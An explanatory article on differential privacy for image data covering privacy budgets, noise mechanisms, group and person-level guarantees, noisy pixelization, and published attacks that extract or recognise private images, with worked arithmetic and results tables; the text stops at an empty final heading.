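# Differential privacy for images: what it guarantees, what it costs in accuracy, and how it is used to release visual datasets

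## What does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any single record in the data behind it. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006 for statistics over databases, such as counts and averages. The US Census Bureau used it for its 2020 census release, and *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) also lists Apple, Meta, Google and LinkedIn as users. Common standards have come more slowly. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, which should help organisations weigh software vendors' claims.

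Institutions that hold pictures of people, like those that hold tables of personal data, may want to share them without exposing anyone. A hospital may have chest X-rays that other hospitals could use to train a diagnostic program, and a city may have street footage that engineers would like to study. Fan notes in *Privacy Challenges and Solutions for Image Data Sharing* that traffic cameras capture number plates and that body-worn cameras may record people and what they were doing. Differential privacy was developed for tables, which makes it awkward to apply to pictures. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a single record of 150,528 numbers, and replacing it with another photograph can change all of them at once.

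Removing names is not enough to protect people's privacy, even in tables. In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, spent $20 on an attack that used the Cambridge voter roll to find Governor William Weld's medical record. Fioretto and colleagues recount that six people on the roll shared Weld's birth date, three of those were men, and only one lived in his zip code. An attacker may not need a voter roll to identify someone in a photograph, because the face is visible. Fan writes that blurring or pixelizing the face gives no guarantee either, since researchers have built attacks that recover information from pictures obscured in these ways.

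Publishing artificial pictures in place of the real ones looked safer until 2023, when Nasr, Hayes and colleagues recovered training photographs from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion makes pictures by removing noise step by step from random static. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in its training set, generated 500 pictures from each, and looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same picture. Among the 175 million generated pictures they found 109 near-copies of training images, and 58% of the extracted images were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. They also extracted 23 images from Google's Imagen model using 1,000 captions, and 1,280 from models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 50,000 small training images. After they removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10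 and trained again, they still recovered 986.

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that these attacks relied on known captions, a searchable training set or several models trained on different subsets, which an outsider may not have. Most of the Stable Diffusion copies also came from images that appeared at least a hundred times in the training data. But Imagen reproduced three images that occurred only once, and memorisation may be worse in medical collections, which are small. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), Dar and colleagues found in 2025 that diffusion models for CT, MRI and X-ray images had memorised about 37% of patient scans. "Synthetic data does not give privacy for free", as Nasr and colleagues put it. Differential privacy gives a hospital a number for how much the release reveals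 about a particular scan, which repairs such as deduplication do not.

### The definition

The definition applies to a procedure, and not to a dataset or a picture. The procedure takes in a dataset, uses some randomness and puts out a result, which may be a number, a model or a set of images. It is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every possible result by no more than a fixed amount. In symbols, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

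Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value gives a stronger guarantee. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

The randomness is essential because exact statistics can reveal information about an individual record. Suppose an institution publishes the exact number of its photographs that show a dog, deletes one photograph at the owner's request, and publishes the number again. If the count drops by one, anyone who knows which photograph was deleted also knows that it showed a dog. In a similar example from Fioretto and colleagues, a firm with 25 employees announces an average salary of $500,000, then hires one more person and announces a new average of $505,000. Anyone can then calculate that the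 new employee earns $630,000.

The term δ (delta) allows some slack in the bound, and it must be small. A procedure that publishes each picture in a dataset, unaltered, with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but with n pictures and δ = 1/n it exposes one picture on average. Researchers therefore set δ below 1/n, ideally well below. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) proposes the largest power of ten that does not exceed 1/n. For CIFAR-10 this is 10⁻⁵, only half of 1/n, though the paper adds that changing δ dramatically has little effect on ε in many settings.

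Differential privacy makes neighbouring datasets hard to tell apart, so the definition of neighbours determines what it protects. In work on images, neighbours usually differ in one image, but there are two conventions for what that means. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) found both in the literature on image generation. Neighbours differ either by the addition or removal of an image, or by the replacement of one image with another. Replacing an image amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the add-or-remove convention may have ε = 2 under replacement. Readers comparing published values of ε should therefore check which convention each uses. Neither convention by itself protects a person who appears in many of the images.

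### A count worked by hand

To meet the definition, a procedure usually computes a quantity and adds noise to it. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which is the most the quantity can change between neighbouring datasets. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 photographs of people at home, of which 1,300 show a dog. Adding or removing one photograph changes the count of dog photographs by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1.

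The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, here 1/ε. At ε = 1, the published count is off by 1 on average, and by more than 3 one time in twenty. At ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, and one error in twenty exceeds 30. The noise does not grow with the collection, so an error of 30 matters little in a count of 1,300 but would make a count of 13 useless.

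To check the guarantee, suppose the published number is 1,301.2. The probability density of any result is proportional to e^(−ε × distance from the true count). With all the photographs in the set, the true count is 1,300 and the distance is 1.2. With one dog photograph missing, the true count is 1,299 and the distance is 2.2. The density at 1,301.2 is therefore higher with the photograph than without it by a factor of e^(2.2ε − 1.2ε) = e^ε, the largest the definition allows. No published number can give a larger factor, because the two true counts differ by only one.

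The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution and requires δ above zero. It measures sensitivity as a straight-line (ℓ2) distance, whereas the Laplace mechanism adds up the absolute changes in all the numbers (ℓ1). Mokhtari and colleagues give the usual rule for ε below 1: the standard deviation must be at least the ℓ2 sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. For a single count, this adds more noise than the Laplace mechanism, but image work rarely releases just one number. If a release has 10,000 numbers and one picture can change each by 1, the ℓ1 sensitivity is 10,000 and the ℓ2 sensitivity is only 100. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each number would have a standard deviation of about 28,000 with the Laplace mechanism and about 970 with the Gaussian.

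### How guarantees combine

Under the composition rule, the ε values of several releases from the same data add up, and so do the δ values. Releasing a dog count and a cat count at ε = 0.5 each gives a total of ε = 1. This sum is a valid upper bound, but it often overstates the privacy loss. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10, while the advanced composition theorem, restated in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), gives about 5.9 with an added δ of 10⁻⁵. Training a model privately involves many small releases, one per step, and would be impractical without this kind of tighter accounting.

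Under the post-processing rule, anything computed only from a differentially private result is just as private. The institution can round the noisy dog count to a whole number, and a stranger can run a denoising program on a noised photograph, without weakening the guarantee. This rule is especially useful for releasing images, because once a set of synthetic images satisfies the definition, anyone can train any number of classifiers on it without further privacy loss, as long as nobody uses the private pictures again.

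Under a property called group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for a group of k records when δ = 0. If someone has four pictures in a collection released with ε = 1 per picture, the guarantee for that person is ε = 4. Their four pictures can change the probability of any output by a factor of up to about 55, compared with 2.7 for a single picture.

### What a value of ε means

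When δ = 0, the factor e^ε limits how much a result can change an attacker's belief. Kazan and colleagues consider a deliberately strong attacker who knows everything about the target and every other record in the dataset, but not whether the target is in it. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds that the target is in the data are multiplied by a ratio after seeing the result. This ratio is the probability of the result with the target's record divided by its probability without it, and the definition caps it at e^ε. An attacker who starts at probability p can therefore end no higher than p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−ε)), which is e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when p is 50%.

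| ε | Largest factor e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who is undecided about whether a picture is in the dataset can become at most fairly suspicious that it is. At ε = 8, the guarantee allows near-certainty, even for an attacker who initially thought the picture's presence very unlikely. Kazan and colleagues also calculate which starting belief allows the largest increase. At ε = 1, it is about 38%, and the belief can rise by up to 24 percentage points. At ε = 8, it is about 2%, and the belief can rise by up to 96 points.

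When δ is above zero, these limits no longer hold with certainty. The exact guarantee is a little weaker than the common but mistaken claim that they hold except with probability δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, Kazan and colleagues show that a belief of 50% stays between 48% and 52% with at least 99% probability. The table remains a good guide for the tiny values of δ in normal use.

These figures are all upper limits, not the success rates of actual attacks. The same limit applies to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. According to *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), the share of true members that an attacker can identify is at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate, plus δ. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and ε = 1, an attacker can identify at most about 2.7% of the members. Nasr and colleagues identified 71% at that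 false-alarm rate when they attacked their own CIFAR-10 diffusion models, which were trained without differential privacy. No training procedure with ε below about 4.2 and a negligible δ could have allowed this.

How close real attackers come to the theoretical limit depends on what they can see and do. For DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers who plant worst-case examples in the training data have measured an ε within about 30% of the theoretical value. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) found a wide gap between measured and theoretical ε, especially at larger ε, in tests where the attacker saw nothing of the training process. A large ε therefore doesn't prove that a release leaks, but it leaves the institution relying on its attackers being weak rather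 than on the mathematical guarantee.

The promise also covers only what an attacker learns because a record is in the data. Kazan and colleagues give the example of a study that links smoking to lung cancer. The study changes what others believe about a known smoker's health, whether or not that smoker took part. Similarly, a program can learn to recognise a disease from a private collection of X-rays, and someone can then run it on the X-ray of a person who was never in the collection. Differential privacy does not prevent this, and a definition that did would rule out learning anything useful from the pictures.

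### What an institution can publish

An institution with private pictures can publish altered photographs, a trained model or synthetic images, and noise is added at a different point for each. With altered photographs, noise is added to each picture's pixels, or to a compressed description of the picture, before it leaves its owner. The neighbours here are two versions of one picture, so the noise has to hide the differences between them. As Fan notes, this has the advantage that nobody has to trust a central body with the originals.

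To train a private model, DP-SGD adds noise during training. At each step it computes a gradient for each example, which is the change that example would make to the model. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The maximum length sets the sensitivity, because no picture can change the sum by more than that amount. The institution can publish the finished model, and under the post-processing rule anyone may use it freely.

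Gong and colleagues sort differentially private methods for generating synthetic images by whether they add noise to features computed from the private images, to the training of the generator, or to the process that produces the new images. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues tried adding noise during training as a defence against their own extraction attack, but their CIFAR-10 diffusion models failed to train even at an ε of around 50. Others had already had more success with small diffusion models, and in 2025 Gong and colleagues compared twelve such methods on seven sensitive datasets.

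## Does the promise cover a picture, a person or everyone in the scene?

In nearly all work on private image classifiers and generators, the record that differential privacy protects is one image. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) think this may be appropriate if each person contributed at most one picture. Few collections meet that condition. Patients come back for follow-up X-rays, phone owners upload hundreds of holiday pictures, and a picture of one person often has other people in it. An ε of 1 per image can therefore give a person much weaker protection.

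### Adding an image or replacing one

Gong and colleagues compared twelve generation methods. Eight define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing an image, three by replacing one, and one works with both definitions. The two definitions protect different facts. Suppose a hospital X-rays all its staff and trains a model on the results. Everyone knows that a particular nurse is in the dataset, so hiding the nurse's presence achieves nothing, but the nurse still wants to hide the diagnosis. The replacement definition protects the diagnosis directly, because both neighbouring datasets contain a record for the nurse, and the picture and diagnosis in that record may differ.

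An add-or-remove guarantee also protects the diagnosis, but less well than its ε suggests. According to *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025), a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private under add-or-remove is (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-private under replacement. For example, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ under add-or-remove become ε = 16 and a δ of about 0.003 under replacement.

Pradhan and colleagues checked whether attackers can exploit the difference between the add-or-remove and replacement guarantees. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, training 2,500 models for each estimate. Half the models were trained with a chosen picture and half with a substitute, such as the same picture with a wrong label. The researchers used the final models' outputs to estimate how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart. When each training step used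 a large share of the data, the measured ε exceeded the add-or-remove value but stayed within the value calculated for replacement. The attack weakened when each step used less data. In a separate test, they planted records in the training data of a small network trained from scratch on purchase records, and the measured ε stayed within the add-or-remove value.

Most software for private training, including the widely used Opacus library, reports the add-or-remove value of ε. An institution whose members are publicly known should calculate ε for replacement instead. Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating it directly for the training procedure because this gives a smaller ε than the doubling rule.

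### A patient with four X-rays

Mokhtari and colleagues count 224,316 images from 64,540 patients in CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection that researchers often use to test medical classifiers. That is about 3.5 images per patient. Their benchmark protects one entry at a time, with ε between 1 and 8, and their rule for δ gives 10⁻⁶ for a collection of this size.

For a patient with four images, the group rule multiplies ε by four. If δ is above zero, it grows too, and much faster. Each image removed multiplies the bound on the probability by e^ε, including any δ terms already built up, and then adds another δ. For k images, δ becomes δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), which is at most k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ because the last term in the sum is the largest.

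| Images of one patient | Guarantee if each image has ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Guarantee if each image has ε = 8, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 10⁻⁶) | (8, 10⁻⁶) |
| 2 | (2, 5 × 10⁻⁶) | (16, 0.006) |
| 3 | (3, 2 × 10⁻⁵) | none: δ exceeds 1 |
| 4 | (4, 8 × 10⁻⁵) | none: δ exceeds 1 |

At ε = 1, an attacker who starts out undecided can reach about 98% certainty about the patient with four images, compared with 73% about a single image. With 64,540 patients, δ should also be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, but it is 8 × 10⁻⁵, or 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ using the exact sum. The hospital can fix this by starting from a δ of 10⁻⁷, which usually raises ε only a little.

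Such a repair is impractical at ε = 8. The formula pushes δ past 1 at the patient's third image, and a δ that high provides no guarantee because no probability can exceed 1. To end with a δ of 10⁻⁶ for four images, the hospital would have to start from about 10⁻¹⁷.

The formula is so pessimistic because it has to hold for every possible procedure. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, derived a much tighter bound for DP-SGD, which picks a random batch of images at each step. The bound uses the chances that a batch contains none, one, two or more of the group's images. If every image has a 1% chance of being picked, about 96% of the steps use none of the patient's four X-rays. In a standard CIFAR-10 set-up with 2,000 steps, ε grew almost in proportion to group size, even for groups of around 50. Under the general formula it grew exponentially, and at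 the lowest noise level a Google software tool based on that formula returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

If CheXpert training followed the same pattern, better accounting would give a patient with four X-rays at ε = 8 a finite ε of a little over 32. But e^32 is about 80 trillion, so the guarantee would rule out almost nothing, and the patient would have little reason to rely on it.

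*Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), which used 110,525 X-rays from 67,205 patients, states that its guarantee applies per image rather than per patient. Other medical papers are less clear. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, describes the guarantee in one place as a limit on the influence of any single record and in another as a limit on the effect of a single individual's data. These are the same only if each patient has one record.

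### Protecting all of a person's pictures

Under person-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by all the pictures of one person. *P3SGD* (2019) used this definition for pathology images, where one patient's tissue can yield many small image patches.

The simplest way to achieve a person-level guarantee is to cap the number of pictures per person before training, then calculate ε for groups of that size. With a cap of one, the image-level and person-level guarantees are identical, but CheXpert would lose 159,776 of its X-rays, or 71%. A higher cap keeps more data but needs a more careful calculation. Ponomareva and colleagues relay a suggestion to set the cap at the median number of examples per person.

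The other way is to change the training. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) sets out the steps for a collection of emails, and they also work for pictures. At each step the program picks people at random instead of examples, and takes up to a fixed number of examples from each person. It averages each person's gradients, shortens the average if it is longer than a set limit, and adds noise to the total. The limit on one person's influence on a step is then the same whether they have four X-rays or 400.

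Ponomareva and colleagues report that this often gives better models than capping for the same amount of computing, especially when data differ a lot from person to person and ε is small. But it requires changes throughout the training software, and none of the well-known libraries offers it ready-made, which is probably one reason image-level guarantees remain so common.

Person-level privacy lowers accuracy more than image-level privacy because a dataset has fewer people than pictures. In CheXpert, a given image has about a 0.45% chance of being in a batch of 1,000 images, while a given patient has about a 1.5% chance of being in a batch of 1,000 patients. Because each patient is sampled more often, the same ε requires more noise or fewer steps. Averaging gradients over several X-rays of one patient offsets some of this, since the average is steadier than the gradient from a single X-ray.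 The problem gets worse with larger units, such as when several hospitals each want protection for all their patients as a group. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that privately fine-tuning a language model typically takes at least tens of thousands of protected units, and few projects could include that many hospitals.

Image results with a limit per person are rare. *A picture's worth a thousand (private) words* (Kong and Syed, October 2025) describes a method developed at Google for generating private synthetic photo albums. Kong and Syed started from YFCC100M, a collection of nearly 100 million openly licensed images, and treated the photos that one user took within the same hour as an album. An AI model wrote a caption for each photo and a summary of each album. They then privately fine-tuned two language models, one to write new album summaries and the other to write photo captions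 that fit a summary. An image generator turned the new captions into pictures.

No user contributed more than one example to either model's training set, so each model's guarantee covers a user, not just a photo. For a user who is in both sets, the two budgets add up. Kong and Syed found that the most common topics in the synthetic albums were very similar to those in the real ones, and they measured how closely the texts resembled the originals at several values of ε. They did not compare these results with image-level protection, so it remains unclear how much quality is lost by limiting each user to one example. The albums also show a scene only as well as a caption can describe it, which may be enough for everyday scenes such as picnics but probably not for X-rays.

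### Bystanders, relatives and repeated frames

Kong and Syed's limit applies to the person who took the photos. The other people in them are a harder problem, because a photo of a birthday party is about everyone in it, while a row in a hospital's billing table is normally about one patient. In an audit for *PAL-Bench* (2026), ten volunteers each went through 200 photos from their own albums, in which people other than the owner appeared repeatedly. Ponomareva and colleagues would also count someone whose home is visible, because a photo of a kitchen can reveal private information even with every face blurred.

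*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) defines differential privacy for examples that belong to several people. Each example comes with a list of the people it concerns. Two datasets are neighbours if their lists are identical and they differ only in the examples that involve one particular person. For photographs, this means that training would give nearly the same model if every picture that includes that person were replaced.

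To meet the definition, they choose a subset of the examples in which nobody appears more than a set number of times. This is easy when every example has one owner. With shared examples, finding the largest possible subset is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in every large case, so they use a simpler procedure that adds examples one by one. With a limit of one picture per person, a group photo of three friends uses up the limit for all three, while separate portraits would supply three pictures. The procedure therefore favours examples that involve few people, and a model meant to recognise crowds would lose many of its most useful training pictures.

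Ganesh and colleagues tested the method on an artificial classification task and on training a transformer, but not on photographs. They note that photographs are difficult because someone has to identify the faces first. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that running face recognition over the whole collection would create a new privacy problem. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better to assign each example to a single owner. The guarantee would then again exclude bystanders.

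Their definition also keeps the lists fixed, so it doesn't formally hide who appeared with whom, which people in a photograph may want to keep private. A stronger definition would remove the person from the lists as well, but existing algorithms for it are too slow to train even modest models. Ganesh and colleagues think a realistic attack that exploits the fixed lists is quite unlikely, though they leave the question open.

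Relatives can expose a person who never contributed anything. If four relatives each upload one picture of the same child, and the release has ε = 1 per uploader, the group rule gives the child ε = 4. The child still has some protection, but it weakens with each additional relative who uploads a picture.

Video produces the same effect much faster. A street camera recording 25 frames per second captures a person's ten-second road crossing in 250 nearly identical frames. At ε = 0.1 per frame, which sounds very strict, the group rule gives that person ε = 25. Treating the whole clip as one record solves this for a single crossing, but not for a commuter who crosses every morning, unless the operator can link the clips.

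Copies of a photograph on the web add up in the same way. If the guarantee is ε = 1 per image, a picture with a hundred copies would have ε = 100. Most of the pictures that Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* had at least a hundred copies. Removing duplicates before training lowers ε for such pictures, as far as the software can recognise the copies.

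### The same person in the public data

Many private image models start from a model already trained on public pictures. The guarantee then covers only the private pictures, because the starting model is the same for both neighbouring datasets. If the starting model has memorised someone's photograph, the final model may reproduce it without breaking the guarantee. Carlini and colleagues extracted photographs of recognisable people from Stable Diffusion, which two of the methods in Gong and colleagues' comparison build on.

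In medicine, the "public" data may be other patients' scans. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, consider it hard to defend treating such data as public, and they measured how much performance drops when those patients are protected too. They trained a classifier on 153,255 X-rays from one collection, once normally and once with differential privacy, then fine-tuned each version privately on five other collections with ε of at most 1. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks an X-ray with a given finding above one without it, so guessing would score 50. The average was 82.1 when the first stage was unprotected and 77.2 when it was private. Even with that drop of about five points, starting from X-rays worked better than starting from ordinary web images,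 which involved no patient data and scored 73.2. The protected unit was again a single X-ray.

If a patient has X-rays in both collections, the two privacy losses add up when both stages are private, and the patient has no overall guarantee when only the second stage is. Such patients are hard to find when the collections come from different hospitals or one comes from the web. Mokhtari and colleagues' benchmark allows almost any public data but excludes cases where private images have leaked into the public set. A check for shared images would still miss a person who appears in different pictures in the two sets.

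## Why does releasing a single photograph take so much noise?

A hospital that trains a classifier on thousands of X-rays needs only enough noise to hide one X-ray's contribution to the total. When someone publishes a single altered photograph, every number in the release comes from that photograph, so the noise has to hide every way the photograph could have been different.

### The arithmetic for one small picture

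A greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, each a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Under the strictest definition of neighbours, any picture may replace any other. Researchers call this local differential privacy, because the owner adds the noise before anyone else sees the data. Every pixel differs by 255 between an all-black picture and an all-white one, so the ℓ1 sensitivity is 255 × 65,536, or about 16.7 million.

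At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism therefore adds noise with a scale of 16.7 million to pixel values that range from 0 to 255. Clipping the results to that range leaves nearly every pixel pure black or pure white. A white pixel stays white 50% of the time, and a black pixel turns white 49.9992% of the time. The Gaussian mechanism has a sensitivity of only 65,280, but it still adds noise with a standard deviation of about 630,000 at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

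Averaging reduces the number of values to protect. Pixelizing the picture in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels leaves 256 averages. Each average can still change by 255, so the ℓ1 sensitivity is 255 × 256 = 65,280, and at ε = 1 the noise scale is 256 times the full range from black to white. With that much noise, a white block comes out white 50% of the time and a black block comes out white 49.8% of the time. Even if the owner published only the average brightness of the whole photograph, the sensitivity would be 255, so at ε = 1 the noise scale would equal the full range.

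The definition of differential privacy limits how much a released photograph can reveal, so a cleverer kind of noise would not help much. Suppose a viewer wants to know whether the photograph shows a face or a lamp, and both are equally likely. At ε = 1, the viewer, like any attacker, can be right at most 73% of the time. Being right 99% of the time requires an ε of at least 4.6. A recognisable photograph answers many such questions at once, so it needs a far larger ε.

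### Protecting a few pixels

Fan introduced a narrower definition of neighbours in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (2018). Two pictures are neighbours if they have the same dimensions and differ in at most m pixels. The owner chooses m to match the size of whatever needs hiding, such as a number plate or a person in the background. The owner doesn't have to find the sensitive area, because the guarantee covers any m pixels in the image.

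The method has three steps:

1. Divide the picture into blocks of b by b pixels and compute the average of each block.
2. Add independent Laplace noise to each average.
3. Move any value below 0 or above 255 back into range, which costs no privacy because it is post-processing.

Changing one pixel from black to white moves the average of its block by 255/b². Changing m pixels moves the averages by at most 255m/b² in total, whether the pixels lie in one block or in several. This maximum is the sensitivity, and the noise scale is 255m/(b²ε).

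Fan's default settings of m = 16, b = 16 and ε = 0.5 give a sensitivity of about 15.9 and a noise scale of about 32 grey levels. Applying the same noise rule to the pixels without averaging would give a scale of 8,160. Before the values are moved back into range, a block is off by 32 levels on average, and about one block in twenty, or 13 of the 256 blocks in the example picture, is off by more than 96. Most of the pixelized picture remains visible. Colour pictures need more noise because one pixel has three values that can change. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (Croft, Sack and Shi, 2021) multiplies the noise scale by the number of colour channels, which triples the noise at the same ε.

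The noise is small because 16 pixels is a very small area. Fan estimates that the area around the eyes in a small face picture takes up about 120 pixels, and a pedestrian in a street scene about 360. Croft and colleagues give the example of a face that covers 100 by 100 pixels, for which m would have to be 10,000. The table shows how much noise each would require with 16 by 16 blocks, and how much protection each gets from the default noise.

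| What should be hidden | Pixels (m) | Noise scale needed for ε = 0.5 | ε under the default noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan's default | 16 | 32 | 0.5 |
| Area around the eyes | 120 | 239 | 3.75 |
| Pedestrian | 360 | 717 | 11.25 |
| Face of 100 × 100 pixels | 10,000 | about 20,000 | 312.5 |
| Whole picture of 256 × 256 | 65,536 | about 131,000 | 2,048 |

The last column follows from the group rule. Two pictures that differ in every pixel are 65,536/16 = 4,096 steps apart, and each step adds 0.5 to ε, for a total of 2,048. Counting blocks gives the same number. A block that goes from black to white changes by 255, which is 8 times the noise scale, so it adds 8 to ε. The 256 blocks together add 2,048.

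Larger blocks reduce the noise but also remove detail. With blocks of 64 by 64 pixels, a whole pedestrian could have ε = 0.5 at a noise scale of only 45. The 256 by 256 picture would then have 16 blocks, and the pedestrian would fill less than a tenth of one. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Differentially Private Image Obfuscation*, Reilly and Fan compared block sizes on iris photographs of 640 by 480 pixels, using a standard score of how similar two pictures look. The best block width was 4 pixels at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, and 10 pixels at ε = 0.1. Above ε = 1, smaller blocks were always better.

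Large photographs come out best, since the noise on each block does not depend on the size of the picture. At the default settings, a street scene of 1920 by 1080 pixels has 8,160 blocks, and Fan reports that a viewer can still recognise the scene and the number of pedestrians. But counting pedestrians requires telling a picture with a given pedestrian from the same picture without one. If ε = 0.5 covered all 360 pixels, a viewer who started out 50% sure the pedestrian was there could become at most 62% sure.

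### Recognising the noised faces

Fan also tested whether a neural network could identify people in the noised pictures. The AT&T face set has ten greyscale photographs of each of 40 people, at 92 by 112 pixels. For each person, Fan picked eight at random for training and kept two for testing. The attacker trained a network on the training pictures, which were labelled by person and obfuscated in the same way as the test pictures, and used it to name the person in each test picture. A second experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, with 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing.

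| Pictures released with | Noise scale | Faces identified (AT&T) | Digits identified (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 blocks, no noise | 0 | 96.25% | 52.13% |
| ε = 1 | 16 | 77.5% | 22.95% |
| ε = 0.5 | 32 | 43.75% | 21.51% |
| ε = 0.3 | 53 | 18.75% | 20.41% |
| ε = 0.1 | 159 | 3.75% | 16.41% |
| Random guessing | | 2.5% | 10% |

Fan took the accuracy figures for pictures without noise from an earlier study by McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, and trained new networks for the noised pictures. The AT&T test set has only 80 pictures, so each accounts for 1.25 percentage points of accuracy. The 3.75% at ε = 0.1 is three correct pictures, where guessing would get two on average. The drop from 77 correct pictures without noise to 35 at ε = 0.5 is much too large to be chance.

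Noise matters less for the digits, where a tenfold increase in ε raises the attacker's accuracy by less than seven points. Fan attributes this to the images' low resolution and mostly pure black and white pixels. At 28 by 28 pixels, a grid of blocks 16 pixels wide leaves four numbers per digit, so the attacker has little information even without noise.

Fan's theorem only limits how well anyone can distinguish pictures that differ in at most 16 pixels, so it is consistent with an attacker identifying 35 of 80 faces at ε = 0.5. Photographs of two different people differ in most of their 10,304 pixels. At the default noise, the bound between two such pictures is the total difference between their block averages divided by 32. If two faces differed by an average of 30 grey levels in each of the 42 blocks, the bound between them would be about ε = 39, which places almost no limit on an attacker.

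The network uses this gap by combining blocks. The noise in each block is independent, so one block reveals little, but a pattern across 42 blocks can still be detected. Training on obfuscated pictures also teaches the network what noised faces look like. Croft and colleagues call this kind of training a parrot attack and consider it a main reason obfuscation needs a formal guarantee.

A guarantee for the whole picture would have stopped the attack. If ε = 0.5 applied to any two pictures, an attacker choosing among 40 equally likely people could be right at most e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 39) = 4.1% of the time. At ε = 1 the limit would be 6.5%. Fan's networks reached accuracies of 43.75% and 77.5%. Conversely, a procedure that lets an attacker identify 77.5% of the faces must have an ε of at least 4.9 for whole pictures.

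The attack failed at ε = 0.1 because noise with a scale of 159 overwhelmed the network. The theorem doesn't guarantee this failure either, since the bound between two pictures that differ everywhere could still be ε = 64. A better network or more training pictures might do better.

At the same m and ε, attack results depend heavily on the method. Fan (2019), in *Differential Privacy for Image Publication*, added noise to blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and then blurred the result. At m = 16 and ε = 1, the network identified 17.5% of the AT&T faces, compared with 77.5% for the 16 by 16 blocks. The formal guarantee is the same for both, but the smaller blocks need 16 times as much noise. When the images were blurred without noise, the network identified 88.75% of the faces.

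Reilly and Fan repeated the attack on AT&T faces using 4 by 4 blocks without the blur, which gives the attacker 644 noisy numbers per face instead of 42. The network identified 10% of the faces at ε = 0.1, 68% at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, and 83% at ε = 5. They recommend using the method at ε of 0.1 or below for strong practical protection.

An attack's success also depends on the set of pictures, so a low attack rate on one collection is weak evidence about another. Croft and colleagues attacked FaceScrub, which has photographs of roughly 500 people in varied poses and lighting. They resized the pictures to 128 by 128 pixels and trained a network on obfuscated versions. With 16 by 16 blocks, the network's accuracy stayed below 2% even without added noise. The same blocks gave 96.25% on the AT&T faces, where the attacker had only 40 people to choose from. *Privacy Blur* (2025) similarly reports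 that recognition attacks on realistic digits and number plates succeed against blurring but are less effective against suitably coarse pixelization.

Video gives an attacker a further advantage, because they can average frames that were noised separately. Over 250 frames of a motionless scene, averaging would reduce noise with a standard deviation of 45 grey levels to about 3, apart from distortion where pixel values are clipped at black or white. Fan suggests adding noise to a face only in the first frame and pasting the same noised face into all the others.

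### Other ways of noising pixels

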